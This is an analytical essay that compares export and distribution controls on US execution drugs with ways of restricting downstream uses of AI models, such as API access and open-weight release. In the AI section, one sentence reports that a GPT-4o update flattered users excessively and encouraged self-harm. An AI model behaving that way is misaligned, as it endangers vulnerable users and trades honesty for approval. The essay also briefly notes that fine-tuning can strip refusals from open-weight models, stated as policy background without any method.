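# What pharmaceutical end-use controls teach about restricting downstream uses of AI models

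## How a drug reaches a prison and how an AI model reaches a user

An end-use control is a rule or contract that lets a company sell a product but forbids a particular use of it. Since 2010, drug makers and European governments have put such controls on the medicines US prisons use for lethal injection, while trying to keep hospitals supplied with them. AI companies and governments have begun trying something similar with AI models. Anthropic, for example, sought assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

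Drugs and AI models raise the same problem. The product has many good uses and one its maker objects to, and some buyer wants it for that use. Often the buyer is a government, which can write laws and keep secrets. The maker could stop selling altogether, but then every other customer would lose the product too. Whether a milder restriction works depends largely on how the product reaches the buyer and who handles it on the way.

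### The drug chain

For the sedative pentobarbital, a chemical company makes the active ingredient, and a manufacturer turns it into an injectable solution, bottles and labels it, and usually sells it to a wholesaler. The wholesaler sells it to a hospital or pharmacy, which supplies the patient. This is the typical route in the US Food and Drug Administration's diagram *A Drug Supply Chain Example*, though a repackager or a second wholesaler sometimes handles the drug too. Manufacturers also sell directly to hospitals, pharmacies and government purchasers, according to CHBRP's *An Overview of the Drug Supply Chain* (2025). Mulcahy and Kareddy found in *Prescription Drug Supply Chains* (2021) that three wholesalers (AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson) account for nearly all of the US market.

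Prisons are at the end of this chain, alongside hospitals, because prison systems buy medicines for sick prisoners from the same wholesalers as everyone else. AFSC's *Cardinal Health, Inc*, a company profile by a Quaker organisation, lists seventeen state prison systems and the federal Bureau of Prisons as customers of Cardinal Health, which also supplies almost 90% of US hospitals. A prison system can therefore order an execution drug through an account that exists for ordinary medical care, as happened in Nevada. According to the Associated Press (2018), the state's prison pharmacy director testified that she ordered such drugs online from Cardinal Health and did not specify the end use.

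By then the manufacturer is at least one sale removed from the prison and may not know that its drug is going there. In *Death-Row Drug Dilemma*, Marris described how Lundbeck, then the only US maker of pentobarbital, learned from reporters that Oklahoma had almost certainly executed three prisoners with its product. The company wrote to the state to object, but "from a legal perspective, we can't control that", its spokeswoman said. At that stage, only the doctor who orders the drug and the pharmacist who dispenses it can refuse. Even this check looked weak in Oklahoma, where a corrections spokesman said that the department picked the drug up from a private pharmacist without a prescription.

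A prison can also obtain a drug through a compounding pharmacy, which makes it from ingredients instead of buying the finished product. Most compounding has nothing to do with prisons. Death Penalty Information Center's *Compounding Pharmacies* gives the examples of leaving out an ingredient a patient is allergic to, or turning a pill into a liquid for a child. But in the *Declaration of Raul Campos* (2019), an associate warden told a federal court that the Bureau of Prisons had obtained pentobarbital's active ingredient from a domestic bulk manufacturer and found a compounding pharmacy to turn it into an injection. The first one-gram sample failed a purity test. The manufacturer refined its process, passed a second test and produced 150 grams.

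This route bypasses the manufacturer and the wholesaler, and so any contract between them. In an email in the same Justice Department file as Campos's declaration, a Reuters reporter wrote that all four companies with FDA approval to make pentobarbital for human use refused to sell it to the department. Yet 88 compounding pharmacies across the country have made injectable pentobarbital, according to a federal review that the Nashville radio station WPLN cited. That many pharmacies probably can't agree on a policy as easily as four companies can, though the pharmacies may all depend on a much smaller number of ingredient makers.

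### Execution methods and the size of a dose

Oklahoma's chief medical examiner, Jay Chapman, devised the three-drug method in 1977. Marris recounts that Chapman chose sodium thiopental to make the prisoner unconscious, pancuronium bromide to paralyse the body and lungs, and potassium chloride to stop the heart. Most states with lethal injection copied him. Critics objected that if the first drug failed, the second would keep the prisoner from showing pain.

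The newer method is a single large overdose of pentobarbital, a drug approved for medical uses that include sedation and the emergency treatment of seizures. Vets also use it to put animals down. Texas, Georgia, Missouri and Tennessee are among the states that use it alone, while Alabama, Florida and Oklahoma have kept three-drug methods that begin with other sedatives, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *State-by-State Execution Protocols*. The federal government executed thirteen people with pentobarbital in 2020 and 2021. It withdrew the method in January 2025, when the Justice Department's *Review of the Federal Execution Protocol Addendum and Manner of Execution Regulations* (2025) found significant uncertainty about whether it causes unnecessary suffering. It brought the method back in April 2026, after the department's *Restoring and Strengthening the Federal Death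 Penalty* (2026) rejected the earlier reading of the science.

Either way, prisons need very little of the drug. The federal execution protocol calls for 5 grams of pentobarbital, according to ABC News' *The drug used in Tennessee's failed execution has come under past scrutiny* (2026), and the Justice Department review lists a standard medical injection as 150 to 200 milligrams. One execution therefore uses about as much as 25 to 33 ordinary injections, and the 150 grams in Campos's account would make thirty execution doses. Marris counted 1,064 executions by injection between 1976 and early 2011. If each had used 5 grams of pentobarbital, the total would have been a little over 5 kilograms.

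Such small quantities make end-use control hard. A manufacturer can't spot a prison's order in its sales figures because the order is lost in normal hospital demand. Diversion is the movement of a product from a permitted buyer or purpose to a forbidden one, and a single diverted shipment can supply several executions. So can one small laboratory. Expiry dates help the manufacturer because states can't rely on old stock indefinitely. For instance, Georgia's pentobarbital expired in March 2013, and the state had to look for more.

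### The two ways a model reaches a user

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. After release, the provider's options depend mostly on who has a copy of that file.

When a provider serves an AI model through an application programming interface (API), it keeps the model file on computers it controls or rents, and customers send requests over a network and receive the answers. (In the drug industry, "API" means active pharmaceutical ingredient.) Every request passes through the provider's machines, which gives the provider powers that no drug manufacturer has. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including checking who customers are, monitoring for misuse and enforcing an acceptable use policy (the list of forbidden uses attached to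 the provider's terms). The provider can also patch or withdraw the model. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that API providers can monitor usage but still have only a narrow view of what customers do with the results. If a customer asks a model to translate some letters or sort a list of names, the provider can read the request but can't see its purpose or what happens to the results afterwards.

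With an open-weight model, the provider publishes the file, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. The provider can't see how the model is used unless somebody tells it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that the provider also can't take the model back. It can publish a corrected version, but users are free to keep the old one. Users can also switch off any filter that runs alongside the model, and can remove the model's own refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of their choosing. Casper and colleagues report that people have already done this to thousands of open-weight text models. They also note that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b was being downloaded over 3 million times a month. OpenAI could not have reversed that release as it did the GPT-4o update.

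Only the licence remains, and after the alleged military use of Meta's models, which Meta's terms prohibited, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concluded that legal protections give little practical security once the weights are public. Hardware is a stronger obstacle, since running and retraining the largest models takes computing power and expertise that few people have. But Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk is therefore concentrated among well-resourced actors, and governments are among the best resourced.

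A vial of pentobarbital seems to fall somewhere between a model served through an API, where the customer needs the provider for every request, and a downloaded model, which the user can run without ever returning to the provider. As with a downloaded model, the maker can't see or control the vial after the sale. But the drug runs out or expires, so the prison has to order more, and each order gives someone a chance to refuse.

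### Models that come through a reseller

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes access to models as a spectrum. Many arrangements fall between a provider's own API and a public download. A cloud company may run another firm's closed model on its machines and sell access to its own customers. A contractor may build a model into software for a government agency. In both cases, the developer's direct customer is not the person who uses the model.

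The reseller's position is then rather like a drug wholesaler's. It knows who the customers are and may hold the records of what they do. Its contract with the developer will determine how much of this the developer sees and whether the developer can cut off one end user without cutting off the reseller. The developer is still better placed than a drug manufacturer if it can update the model or end the reseller's access, although ending access would also affect all of the reseller's other customers. If the weights are public, the developer can do neither. A hosting company can turn a customer away, but the customer can take the same file to another host.

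### Controlling the user or controlling the use

A drug control can restrict the user, as a ban on sales to prisons does, or the use, as a ban on use in executions does. The two are easy to confuse because a seller who cares about the use will often settle for checking the user.

User control is easier to apply because a seller can check a name, an address and a pharmacy licence. It is also cruder, since a prison doctor may need pentobarbital for a prisoner with severe seizures, and a ban on the buyer blocks that too. Buyers can also lie. Lain, in *Lethal Injection Then and Now*, quotes an Ohio corrections official who told a colleague how to approach a seller: "make sure you say we are the Department of Mental Health". Use control fits the objection much better, but somebody has to be able to observe the use. The Nevada order, which came from a real prison pharmacy and used no false name,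 defeated use control because it didn't state the drug's purpose.

Customer verification for AI models means checking who a buyer is, and sometimes what they will use the product for, before granting access. It mostly controls who can use a model, while an acceptable use policy controls what they can use it for. Sellers and governments can apply either kind of control at four points.

| Point of control | Medicines | API-served models | Open-weight models |
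|---|---|---|---|
| At the border | A government refuses an export licence, the permission that a listed product needs to leave the country | A government or provider bars access from abroad | A government can act only before publication |
| At the sale | Chosen wholesalers agree in writing not to supply certain buyers or uses (restricted distribution) | The provider verifies customers and sets a use policy | The provider attaches a licence to the download |
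| During use | A doctor or pharmacist can refuse; the manufacturer is absent | The provider monitors requests, filters them and closes accounts | Only a hosting company, if there is one, can watch or refuse |
| In court afterwards | The manufacturer or wholesaler sues to recover the drug or bar its use | The provider sues for breach of its terms | The provider sues over the licence, if it learns of the breach |

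Governments enforce border controls. *Death Penalty Drugs and the International Moral Marketplace* (Gibson and Lain, 2015) argues that European governments spent decades promoting abolition of the death penalty through international law, without success, and made much more progress once they stopped exports of the drugs. Controls at the point of sale need middlemen to cooperate. Wholesalers do run such systems for manufacturers, and in 2017 a McKesson shareholder asked the company to report on how well its own system worked. Staff at the US securities regulator (SEC, 2017) let McKesson leave the proposal out of its proxy materials as a matter of ordinary business, so outsiders did not get the report by that route.

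The biggest difference between medicines and API-served models, shown in the third row, is that an API provider is present at the moment of use and a drug manufacturer is not. Courts act last, which can be too late. Lain describes a Nevada judge who barred the state from using one company's drug, but also an Arkansas case in which the state's highest court lifted the orders against the state and four executions followed.

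### Four questions for any end-use control

A sole manufacturer can block supply alone, at least until the buyer finds another product. When there are dozens of possible sources, a buyer refused by one goes to another.

The party that objects to a use often cannot see it. Many US states have passed secrecy laws that hide from manufacturers, as well as the public, who supplies execution drugs and who carries out executions. Texas's law, as the Death Penalty Information Center quotes it, covers anyone who makes, transports, tests, compounds or supplies an execution drug.

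A blocked buyer may give up, deceive a seller, find a less scrupulous one, or substitute another product or method. Marris already expected substitution in early 2011, when sodium thiopental was running out and Oklahoma had moved to pentobarbital. A customer who loses access to a leading closed model can likewise switch to an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

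A manufacturer that can't prevent the forbidden use of a drug without blocking the others can stop making it, but then patients lose it too. Similarly, an AI provider that shuts out a whole country or industry cuts off customers who wanted the model for something harmless.

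## Britain, Italy and the EU block exports of execution drugs

States first ran short of sodium thiopental, the anaesthetic in Chapman's three-drug method. They couldn't leave it out because, in the Supreme Court's view, the other two drugs carry an unacceptable risk of suffocation and pain without a proper dose of it. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, quotes that view in *Cook v. Food & Drug Administration* (2013). By 2009 the whole country relied on one manufacturer for the drug, the hospital-drug company Hospira.

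### Hospira's move to Italy

The thiopental shortage began as an ordinary supply failure. Hospira made the drug in North Carolina until 2009, when it lost its source of the active ingredient. It planned to resume production at its plant near Milan, but the Italian government opposed the death penalty. In December 2010 the Italian parliament pressed for assurances that no thiopental would be used in executions, and the Italian authorities wanted Hospira to control the drug's distribution all the way to the final user.

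Hospira could not promise that, because its wholesalers supplied prisons as well as hospitals. In January 2011 the company left the thiopental market, explaining that it could not prevent diversion to prisons and would not risk liability in Italy if it happened.

Italy had asked for a guarantee that Hospira couldn't give, though it had never banned the export. A demand for reasonable precautions might have kept the drug on the market, since another manufacturer, Lundbeck, wrote such precautions into its distribution contracts later the same year. Instead, US hospitals and prisons both lost their supply of thiopental. Most anaesthetists had already switched to propofol, but their professional society protested that some patients still needed the older drug.

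### Dream Pharma and the British control

Several states had started looking for suppliers abroad before Hospira quit. They found Dream Pharma, a small wholesaler that operated from a driving school in west London. According to the D.C. Circuit, a facility in Austria produced unfinished thiopental, a British company called Archimedes Pharma prepared and marketed it, and Dream Pharma sold it to US prison systems. In *Beaty v. Food and Drug Administration* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia named Arizona, California, South Carolina, Georgia and Tennessee as importing states.

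Britain had no rule against these sales. The business secretary, Vince Cable, at first declined to make one, arguing that thiopental had medical uses and that the states would find it elsewhere. The campaign group Reprieve took the government to court, and at the end of November 2010 Cable required a licence for any export of thiopental to the United States.

Cable's worry about patients hardly applied in this case, because US hospitals had been buying from Hospira, not from London. The worry about other sellers was better founded, since Nebraska and South Dakota bought thiopental from a company in Mumbai, which promised in April 2011 to stop. The British control also came too late for the parcels that had already left, and it was the US Drug Enforcement Administration that seized Georgia's stock in March 2011, because of doubts about whether the state had imported it legally.

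Britain now applies the EU's rules on barbiturates, which it kept after leaving the EU, and adds its own control on exports of pancuronium bromide and propofol to the United States. According to *Export controls*, the government's guidance to exporters, officials will refuse a licence if the drug is for an execution, or if they see "an unacceptable risk" that someone will divert it to one. The control also covers drugs that go through a third country, but only if the exporter knows that they will end up in the United States.

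An applicant for an individual licence under Britain's EU-derived rules must submit an undertaking signed by the end user or stockist. The signatory states what the goods are for and who will use them, and promises not to use them in a lethal injection or pass them on knowing or suspecting that they will be used in one. Italy had asked Hospira to take responsibility for everyone further down the supply chain. Under the British rules, each buyer makes a promise about its own conduct, which a company can obtain, although a dishonest buyer could still sign.

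### How the EU rule works

The EU adapted an existing regulation on torture and execution equipment. Since 2006 the regulation had banned exports of goods with no other practical use, such as gallows and electric chairs, and required licences for goods that police and prisons might use properly or abuse. In December 2011 the European Commission added short- and intermediate-acting barbiturate anaesthetics, including thiopental and pentobarbital, to the goods that required a licence. Listing the whole class was sensible because Oklahoma had already shown how easily a state could swap one barbiturate for another.

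The EU updated the lists again in 2014, then rewrote the procedures in 2016 and gave the drugs their own list. *Regulation (EU) 2019/125* (2019) codifies the original law and its amendments into a single text. An amendment in 2025 added a good deal of equipment. The Omega Research Foundation, which monitors the trade in such goods, describes additions ranging from hoods and leg irons to projectile launchers, but no medicines.

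How much paperwork an exporter faces depends mainly on where the drug is going. A general export authorisation covers many destinations. This is a standing permission that saves the exporter from applying to a national authority. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), a country qualifies if it has abolished the death penalty for all crimes and confirmed this in an international agreement. Countries outside the Council of Europe must have ratified, without reservation, a protocol to the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights. Togo and the Dominican Republic joined the list of eligible countries this way, followed by The Gambia and Madagascar. Exporters must still meet conditions, and a national authority can withdraw the permission from a company if it reasonably suspects the company cannot comply.

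Exporters must apply for authorisation to ship anywhere else, including the United States. An individual authorisation covers one end user or consignee in one country. A global authorisation covers several named end users or distributors, in one or more countries, so the company does not have to apply for each shipment. A company must show that it has controls to prevent sales for executions to get a global authorisation, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020). This gives companies a commercial reason to police their distributors, because those that do can ship with less delay.

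The authority reviews each application for the drug's intended use and the risk of diversion. It must refuse the export if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone might use the drug for capital punishment, even without proof that they will. It can still approve sales to hospitals in countries that execute people, as long as nothing suggests that the shipment will be used in an execution.

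An exporter refused by one of the 27 national authorities might try another, so the regulation requires each authority to report its refusals to all the others. For three years after a refusal, any authority considering an essentially identical deal must consult the one that refused. If it approves the deal anyway, it must explain its decision to the Commission and every member state.

### Licences granted and refused

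Authorities refused fewer than three in a hundred export applications between 2017 and 2024. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Report from the Commission* (2025) give yearly totals that add up to 2,041 authorisations and 57 refusals. But these totals combine medicines with pepper spray, shackles and other equipment. In 2024, drugs accounted for 82 of the 248 authorisations, and Germany issued 39 of those 82. Authorities refused two applications that year, one of them to export pentobarbital sodium to Israel. The Commission does not give the reason.

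EU countries licensed thiopental sodium for Iran, Iraq, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Somalia, which all have the death penalty but use methods other than lethal injection, so authorities seem to be controlling the use and not just the country. No EU country reported licensing these barbiturates for any US buyer in 2024, whether a prison or a hospital, although the United States does appear among the destinations for law-enforcement equipment. The United States also can't qualify for the general authorisation.

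That could mean that the rule stops the trade, that nobody tries any more, or that US import law would keep European thiopental out anyway, and the figures don't show which. They also leave out exports under the general authorisation, and one authorisation can cover any quantity. No national authority told the Commission of a breach between 2017 and 2019, but the regulation didn't require authorities to report breaches.

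In 2020 the Commission concluded that the regulation had improved control of EU trade, but that its effect on executions abroad was harder to assess. A second review, in December 2025, found the regulation still fit for purpose, according to the European Commission's *Anti-torture measures*. The 2020 review also records that an organisation working against the misuse of medicines told the Commission that the list covered only 2 of the 14 drugs then named in US execution protocols. When US states switched from barbiturates to other sedatives, the regulation did not cover the replacements. The EU could have added more drugs, and it considered adding propofol when Missouri planned to use it, but each addition means that manufacturers need a licence to export the drug even for ordinary patients.

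### The FDA at the US border

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had clear legal grounds to stop Dream Pharma's shipments. Under US law, a drug is misbranded if it comes from an establishment not registered with the agency, and neither Dream Pharma nor Archimedes had registered. Thiopental also lacked FDA approval, although doctors had used it since the 1930s. According to the D.C. Circuit, the agency detained the first two shipments, then released them after state officials explained that the drugs were for executions. Britain would soon block exports because of that same use.

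In 2011 the FDA made this a policy, announcing that, in deference to law enforcement, it would no longer review shipments of thiopental for executions. Death row prisoners in Arizona, California and Tennessee sued.

The prisoners faced a difficult precedent. In 1980 other prisoners had asked the FDA to seize lethal-injection drugs from several states, and the agency had refused. The Supreme Court ruled in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts could not review such a decision, because an agency may choose which violations to pursue. The new case depended on the wording of the import law, under which a drug that merely appears misbranded or unapproved "shall be refused admission". The district court held that "shall" gave the FDA no discretion, and in March 2012 it permanently barred the agency from admitting such thiopental.

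The D.C. Circuit upheld the ruling in July 2013 but struck out the lower court's order that the FDA tell the states they must hand over the foreign thiopental they already held.

The ruling could make it harder to treat patients during drug shortages. The FDA sometimes lets in unapproved foreign medicines when US hospitals run short, and Karst (2013), in *FDA Racks Up a Circuit Court Loss in Imported and Unapproved Thiopental*, asked whether the ruling endangered that programme. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported in *FDA Loses Major Case Testing Its Enforcement Discretion* that Judge Ginsburg accepted that the agency might lose some freedom to admit unapproved drugs, but pointed to other legal routes, such as classing a medicine as an investigational drug. In a later lawsuit against a competitor, Exela Pharma Sciences still argued that *Cook* had made the whole shortage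 programme illegal.

### The 2015 shipments from India

Texas and Arizona tested the order in 2015 by importing more thiopental. The supplier's name is blacked out in FDA documents, but BuzzFeed News identified it as Harris Pharma, the business of Chris Harris, a dealer in Kolkata. Nebraska paid Harris about $54,000 and never received its drugs.

Texas presented its vials for import on 24 July 2015, and customs officers detained them twelve days later. A refusal notice from the FDA's Dallas office lists 1,000 pieces. The labels had the drug's name, a statement that it was sterile and available only on prescription, and the words "For law enforcement purpose only," but no directions or warnings.

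A drug counts as "new", and so needs approval, unless experts generally recognise it as safe and effective under the conditions that its labelling prescribes, recommends or suggests. Texas argued in its defence that the FDA had nothing to judge because the labels stated no conditions. In its final decision, the FDA (2017) answered that a label can suggest a use without stating it, and that these labels suggested lethal injection. The agency also pointed out that, on Texas's reading, an importer could avoid the approval system by leaving the instructions off.

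Texas also argued that the courts had decided *Cook* wrongly. The FDA replied that the order bound it until a court changed it, and gave Arizona the same answer in a parallel decision. The agency said it did not wish to interfere with lawful executions and that Texas could still import thiopental with FDA approval and proper labels. This option had little practical value because, according to the same letter, nobody was marketing an approved version for any use.

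The decision took 21 months, and Texas sued before it was made. The Week's *The Justice Department wants to stop the FDA from regulating death-penalty drugs* reported that the lawsuit concerned 1,000 vials and that there was tension over the issue inside the Trump administration.

### The Justice Department's 2019 opinion

In May 2019 the Justice Department sided with Texas. Its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the FDA has no authority over articles intended for executions. The office's opinion, *Whether the Food and Drug Administration Has Jurisdiction over Articles* (2019), starts from the fact that US law defines a drug partly by its intended use. For instance, the FDA regulates medical gases but not chemically identical industrial ones, and treadmills for rehabilitation but not for recreation. Thiopental could likewise be a drug when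 used in a hospital but not when used in an execution.

The opinion then relies on a 2000 Supreme Court ruling that the FDA could not regulate cigarettes as ordinarily sold. The Court reasoned that the FDA could never find cigarettes safe and would have to ban them, while Congress clearly expected them to stay on sale. The Office of Legal Counsel applied the same reasoning to execution drugs. It argued that no drug can be "safe and effective" for killing someone, so FDA regulation would amount to a ban, yet Congress has repeatedly authorised the death penalty on the assumption that lawful means exist.

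The parallel may be valid but limited. An import ban on unapproved thiopental left the states with other drugs and other methods, so it did not threaten the death penalty as an FDA ban would have threatened cigarettes. The Office of Legal Counsel would presumably reply that the FDA's authority, once accepted, extends to every drug and device that a state might use.

The opinion did not overrule *Cook*. The Office of Legal Counsel noted that neither the parties nor the district court in that case had addressed whether the FDA had authority in the first place. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Department of Justice Asserts That Food and Drug Administration 'Lacks Jurisdiction'* (2025) adds that the opinion lacks the force of law as long as the injunction remains. But the opinion showed that the American restrictions were vulnerable, because a government that wanted to let the drugs in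 could challenge the FDA's authority without changing the European rules.

### Governments or companies?

Gibson and Lain argue that European governments drove the restrictions on execution drugs, though the usual account credits drug companies, mostly European, that refused to take part in executions. They also argue that the market has replaced formal law as the main way international norms restrain the US death penalty.

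The history of thiopental supports them on one important point, because companies objected long before any government acted and the sales continued anyway. Abbott Laboratories, which made the drug before it spun off Hospira in 2004, wrote to prison systems in 2001 asking them not to use it in executions. Hospira sent similar letters in 2010, but the states carried on. The difference in January 2011 was that Hospira faced legal liability in Italy. Dream Pharma is an even clearer example, since it had shown no objection to selling the drug until Britain required a licence.

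The timing suggests that a manufacturing problem, rather than government action, started the thiopental shortage, and that governments then blocked the two obvious ways to relieve it. Hospira stopped production in 2009 because it lacked an ingredient, and US states were buying from London before Italy or Britain had acted.

Pentobarbital is a harder case for the thesis. Lundbeck was Danish, but it was also the only US maker of the drug, so its vials did not have to be exported from Europe. It restricted its distributors in July 2011, five months before the EU listed barbiturates. For the many execution drugs outside the EU's list, the 2020 review credits voluntary distribution controls at several European companies. Various stakeholders told the European Commission that these controls were working. Gibson and Lain could answer that the companies were responding to the norms of their home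 countries, and the conditions on global authorisations do show governments rewarding company controls. But the influence of those norms is much harder to establish than Hospira's fear of an Italian court.

The thesis is probably right about thiopental but overstated for the shortage as a whole. Companies' objections had little effect until a government set a penalty for ignoring them or a company was willing to change how it sold the drug.

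### Why the border worked for thiopental

Because the drug had only one US manufacturer, a single foreign parliament could cut off the normal supply. Replacement supplies came from a few dealers whom reporters and campaigners could find.

The drug also had to be shipped physically. A parcel of vials has a sender, a consignee and a label, and an officer can hold it for 21 months during a legal dispute. Someone in another country can download an AI model's weights without the files passing through customs.

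Europe's controls did not apply to a seller in Kolkata, so stopping the Indian vials depended on the FDA. The agency had been willing to let execution drugs in, and it changed its practice only because prisoners found an import statute that required it to block them. US law gave prisoners no similar way to make the agency act against drugs distributed within the country. The FDA told Texas that the *Cook* order did not require it to act against domestically distributed thiopental, even if the drug was unapproved or misbranded.

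That meant border controls had little effect on a state that could find a drug domestically. Texas had already switched its execution protocol to pentobarbital when it told the FDA that it wanted the detained thiopental as a reserve.

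## Lundbeck, Akorn and Pfizer write execution bans into distribution contracts

European export rules did not cover Lundbeck's American-made pentobarbital. In January 2011, the company said it had no legal control over how prisons used the drug. Its Danish head office also argued that the matter was beyond its control because the drug was produced at an American plant, as Buhmann (2012) recounts in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*.

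### Lundbeck changes its mind

Reprieve and Amnesty International pressed Lundbeck to keep the drug away from executioners. Lundbeck's chief executive, Ulf Wiinberg, considered withdrawing it, but doctors objected that some patients had no comparable alternative. In March he also rejected campaigners' suggestion to rewrite the distribution contracts to ban sales to prisons. "We don't believe it will work and we will not do it," he said (Olsen and Ritter, *Danish company won't withdraw US execution drug*). Lundbeck sold about 50 million doses a year and argued that distributors could not track every vial.

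The company instead wrote to prisons. By May it had written to prisons in eleven states and none had answered, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Sole Provider of New Drug for U.S. Executions Faces Ethical Dilemma*.

Meanwhile, pressure on Lundbeck grew. The Danish pension fund Unipension sold all its Lundbeck shares in May, partly over its handling of the issue, and the much larger fund ATP opened talks with the company. In June, *The Lancet* published a letter from 63 doctors who were "appalled at the inaction of Lundbeck". That month Wiinberg met Reprieve and began to talk about specialist wholesalers and end-user clauses. On 29 June he still said that "in the U.S., no one controls the end use of any medicine", as Death Penalty News' *Lundbeck Won't Pull Controversial Drug* (2011) records. On 1 July, Lundbeck announced that it would control who could buy the drug.

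Reprieve told the pensions magazine IPE that investors had been crucial. Lundbeck replied that foreign investors had shown almost no interest, though it acknowledged taking the views of ATP and other Danish funds into account. Investors and bad publicity probably explain why the company wanted to act, but it also needed a workable method, and Amnesty told Buhmann that the method came from Reprieve. Wiinberg had objected in March that nobody could follow every vial. The new system checked who was buying the drug instead of tracking each vial.

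### How Lundbeck's system worked

Under the old arrangement, several distributors filled orders from any customer with the required federal and state licences for controlled substances. A licence shows that a buyer is allowed to hold the drug, but not how the buyer intends to use it.

Lundbeck (2011) replaced this with a "drop ship" programme, in which the manufacturer sells directly to the hospital and a wholesaler only delivers. This removed the independent wholesalers who might have resold pentobarbital. The shipper was a division of Cardinal Health, which had distributed the drug before. The Associated Press (2011) reported that manufacturers already sold about 9% of their products by drop shipping, typically expensive cancer treatments and drugs in low demand.

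Lundbeck then had to clear each order before it shipped, though the Associated Press described Cardinal as doing the reviewing, so the two companies may have shared the work. This made Lundbeck a little more like a company that serves an AI model through an API, because it now saw every order, but it still didn't see what the customer did with the drug afterwards.

The reviewer's rule was to refuse any prison in a state that was carrying out executions. This was a control on the user, since a prison in Texas could not buy the drug for any purpose, while a prison in a state without the death penalty still could.

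Every other buyer had to sign a form before receiving the drug, promising that the purchase was for its own use, that it would not pass the drug on without Lundbeck's written permission, and that it would not make the drug available for executions. Any buyer that broke these promises would lose access to the drug.

Lundbeck admitted that it could not guarantee the restrictions would work, since it had never sold directly to prisons. It also could not control vials it had already sold. Ohio had 40 grams, enough for the seven executions it had scheduled through February 2012, and Texas had enough for eight more. The drug has a shelf life of about two years, so these stocks could last into 2013. On the day of the announcement, Olsen and Bluestein noted in *Danes restrict US use of death penalty drug* that suppliers who already held the drug might still be free to sell it.

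One industry consultant told the Associated Press that the system protected Lundbeck by letting it prove it had done everything it could. That may have been part of its appeal, but the restriction also seems to have limited states' access to the product it covered. Alabama ran out of pentobarbital and adopted a different sedative in September 2014, and Georgia turned to a compounding pharmacy.

### Akorn inherits the restriction

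Lundbeck sold pentobarbital to the Illinois company Akorn in December 2011. It had wanted to sell earlier but waited until it had restricted the drug, according to Fox News' *Danish drug maker sells drug used in US executions*. The sale could easily have ended the restrictions, since Akorn was an American company that had made no public promise about executions. Lundbeck therefore made the restrictions part of the deal, and Akorn agreed to continue them, as The Pharma Letter's *Lundbeck divests three branded injectables to Akorn* (2011) reported.

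The agreement covered pentobarbital but not Akorn's other drugs. More than three years later, court documents showed that Alabama planned to use Akorn's midazolam, the sedative that several states had adopted after losing pentobarbital. Akorn restricted midazolam and the painkiller hydromorphone only after that, in March 2015. It stopped selling any product directly to prisons and sold these two only through selected wholesalers, who agreed to use their "best efforts" to keep the drugs out of prisons. This promise was weaker than Lundbeck's, because a wholesaler can use its best efforts and still fail. Akorn also offered prisons a full refund for anything they had already bought for executions.

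Such contracts were common by then. The Marshall Project's *Controlled Substances* (2015) reports that when Indiana announced it would use Par Pharmaceuticals' anaesthetic Brevital in executions, Par barred its wholesalers from selling the drug to prisons or to other wholesalers that might resell it to prisons. Without the second ban, a prison could buy from a dealer that had no contract with Par. Drug companies already used similar controls to prevent counterfeiting and to keep drugs that cause birth defects away from pregnant women.

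### Pfizer's 2016 policy

Pfizer acquired several execution drugs when it bought Hospira in 2015. In May 2016 it restricted seven products, including midazolam, propofol, potassium chloride, hydromorphone and the paralytic pancuronium bromide. Hospitals use some of these every day, which may be why Pfizer did not review every order as Lundbeck did. Pfizer said the medicines had to remain immediately available to patients.

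Under its 2016 policy statement, Pfizer sold the seven products only to chosen wholesalers, distributors and direct purchasers, on condition that they did not resell them to prisons for lethal injections. Government buyers had to certify that they would use the drugs only for "medically prescribed patient care". Pfizer said it would monitor distribution and act on any breach. A prison could therefore still buy midazolam to treat a sick prisoner, which Lundbeck's rule would not have allowed, but the seller had to trust the prison's certification.

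| | Lundbeck, 2011 | Akorn, 2015 | Pfizer, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Pentobarbital | Midazolam and hydromorphone, in addition to pentobarbital | Seven products |
| Seller | Lundbeck, with Cardinal delivering | Selected wholesalers | Selected wholesalers and distributors |
| Forbidden buyers | Prisons in states carrying out executions | All prisons | Prisons buying for executions |
| Promise | Buyer will not resell the drug or allow its use in executions | Wholesaler will use "best efforts" | Seller will not supply executions; government buyer certifies patient care |
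| Main check | Review before each shipment | Left to the wholesaler | Monitoring of distribution |

A distributor that broke Pfizer's rules could be liable for breach of contract and lose the right to sell any Pfizer medicine, as Robert Dunham of the Death Penalty Information Center explained in Scientific American's *Pfizer Ban on Lethal Drug Sales Complicates Executions in 20 States*. Few wholesalers would risk that for a few vials of a paralytic, so violations were more likely to come from carelessness than from greed.

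Pfizer's announcement made headlines because all 25 FDA-approved makers of potential execution drugs now opposed that use (Dyer 2016, *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions*). *The New York Times* called Pfizer the last open-market source. The Intercept's *Pfizer's Death Penalty Ban Highlights the Black Market in Execution Drugs* objected that this overstated the announcement's importance. Pfizer had never been known to supply a state with execution drugs, and most states still executing people had already turned to anonymous compounding pharmacies. Texas said it expected no effect.

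The objection is mostly right about 2016. Hospira had prohibited the use of its drugs in executions before Pfizer bought it. More than 20 states used combinations that included drugs on Pfizer's list, but few were executing anyone. Only six states had carried out executions in 2015, and two of those, Florida and Oklahoma, had since stopped because of litigation. The policy mattered more for the future, because a state that wanted to resume three-drug executions would find it harder to buy the drugs from a regular wholesaler.

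### What the companies stood to lose

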